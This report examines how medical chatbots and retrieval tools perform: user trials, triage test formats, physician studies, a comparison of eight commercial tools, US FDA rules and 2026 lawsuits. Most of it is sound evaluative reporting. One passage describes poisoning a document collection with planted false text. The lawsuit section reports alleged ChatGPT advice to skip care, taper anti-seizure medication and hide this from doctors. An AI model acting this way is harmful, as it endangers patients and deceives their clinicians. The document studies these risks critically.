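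A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the chats, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Many users also failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. The models could be inconsistent too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

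A better document store would have fixed little of this. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so extra knowledge could have added at most about five percentage points. The researchers included a model that adds internet search, and no group did better than the controls.

The control group chose the right action no more often than participants who used a model, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Press coverage can make this result sound worse than it was. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, as saying that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial took place in 2024, and current models may be better at asking for missing details.

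The format of a test can change how dangerous a chatbot looks. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of cases that needed more urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that this figure combines 16 versions of each case, and that on the basic versions it made this mistake in only one of four cases. The paper also reports tests of six other models on ordinary descriptions of the same cases. The models were right 84.7% of the time when the description included objective data such as test results, but only 72.6% when it gave symptoms alone, which is usually all a patient has.

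Physicians seem to benefit more from AI than the public does, but they also leave good advice unused. In the randomised trial from Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of leading models working alone. Physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Had they included them all, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's. Like most studies in this field, the trial used written cases and did not follow what happened to patients.

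### How bad documents reach an answer

A retracted paper matches a question as well as it did before the retraction. Unless the developer removes it from the collection, the system may put it in the prompt instead of a sound paper, and the passage the model receives may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

A retracted claim may remain even after the paper is deleted. If the developer had a model rewrite papers as questions and answers, the claim is still in the rewritten text. Later reviews that relied on the paper may also repeat the claim, and the model itself may have learned it during training.

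Outdated documents can have the same effect, but nobody may have marked them as wrong. Wong and colleagues found an answer that used projected figures from a source several decades old, although actual data were available.

Someone can also corrupt a document collection on purpose by publishing false text where the system will collect it. Even in a large collection, a single false passage can reach the model if it closely matches a question. The risk is greatest for systems that search the open web and lower for those whose developers control what goes into the collection.

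Text written to persuade causes a milder version of the same problem. Wong and colleagues saw answers that cited paid advertisements for a medication without saying so. Another answer cited a press release from the "American College of Pediatricians" without explaining that it is a socially conservative advocacy group.

Automatic checks may miss errors that come from the retrieved documents. An answer that repeats a false passage gets a high faithfulness score, and a verifier that searches the same store may accept the claim. To catch the error, the developer has to compare the answer with an independent source or check the documents' dates, authorship and any retractions.

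### Eight commercial tools

*Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, August 2026) compared eight commercial retrieval tools: Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt, Scite and OpenEvidence, a search system for clinicians.

ChatGPT wrote 12 questions about treatment, causes and prognosis, and each tool answered them. ChatGPT then listed the medical concepts in the eight answers to each question, and the concepts were sorted into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". Information scientists advised at each step. The tools did not differ significantly in how many must-have (P = 0.95) or nice-to-have (P = 0.16) concepts they covered, and none consistently covered them all.

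With only 12 questions, the comparison could easily have missed real differences. The list of concepts came from the tools' own answers, so a warning that all eight left out could not count against any of them. Coverage measures completeness, and a tool could mention every concept while getting a dose wrong or citing a paper that doesn't support its claim. The comparison also didn't include a model without retrieval, so it isn't evidence that the tools' document collections helped.

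*Battle of the Bots*, a larger test that scored correctness, did find differences. It put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 AI tools. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest, and OpenEvidence was significantly better than five of the others. Most of the tools still missed some of the same questions. When asked about risk factors for infection after a fracture, for example, most chose familiar conditions such as diabetes instead of smoking, the factor named in the guideline. A doctor who checks one tool against another could therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

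### US rules on software that clinicians can review

US law treats some decision-support software for clinicians differently from software for patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device, and so falls outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines;
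- it gives recommendations to health professionals;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance, which it can revise without a new law.

Retrieval with citations seems well suited to the fourth condition because it shows the professional where a recommendation came from. But the results of Chanda and colleagues suggest that being able to review the evidence protects less than lawmakers assumed. The physicians in that study had to read and judge every cited passage, whereas a busy doctor may not open the sources at all. Even so, most of those who saw apparent support for a wrong answer gave up their correct one.

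The exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients. Such software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, but a product that offers only general health information may not. Whether a general chatbot counts therefore depends largely on what the company says it is for.

Developers can also have a clinician check each answer before the patient sees it. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (Jamil, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish diabetes app that works this way. This is safer than sending answers straight to patients, but it takes clinicians' time, and a convincing citation could mislead the clinician too.

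### Reported harm in 2026

Several people sued OpenAI in 2026 over medical advice from ChatGPT. They allege that the advice caused harm, but this has not been verified.

- Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, says that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.
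- The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February, say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure drug that kept their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also say it advised her to hide the change from her doctors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports.
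- A third lawsuit blames ChatGPT's treatment advice for a man's mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

In the second case, the cause of the confirmed death is still in doubt. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to it. To verify such a case, an investigator would need the full chat records for what the model advised, medical records for what the patient did, and a medical judgement on whether the outcome would otherwise have been different.

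Even verified cases could not show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody counts the people who received good advice or ignored bad advice. They also would not show whether a specialised collection could have prevented the harm. If the allegations are true, the advice to Winters was wrong about how urgent the symptoms were, and the advice to Wan helped a patient do something dangerous without a doctor. Accurate documents might have corrected the first mistake. In the second case, a system could have retrieved an accurate passage on reducing the dose and still done harm by helping at all.
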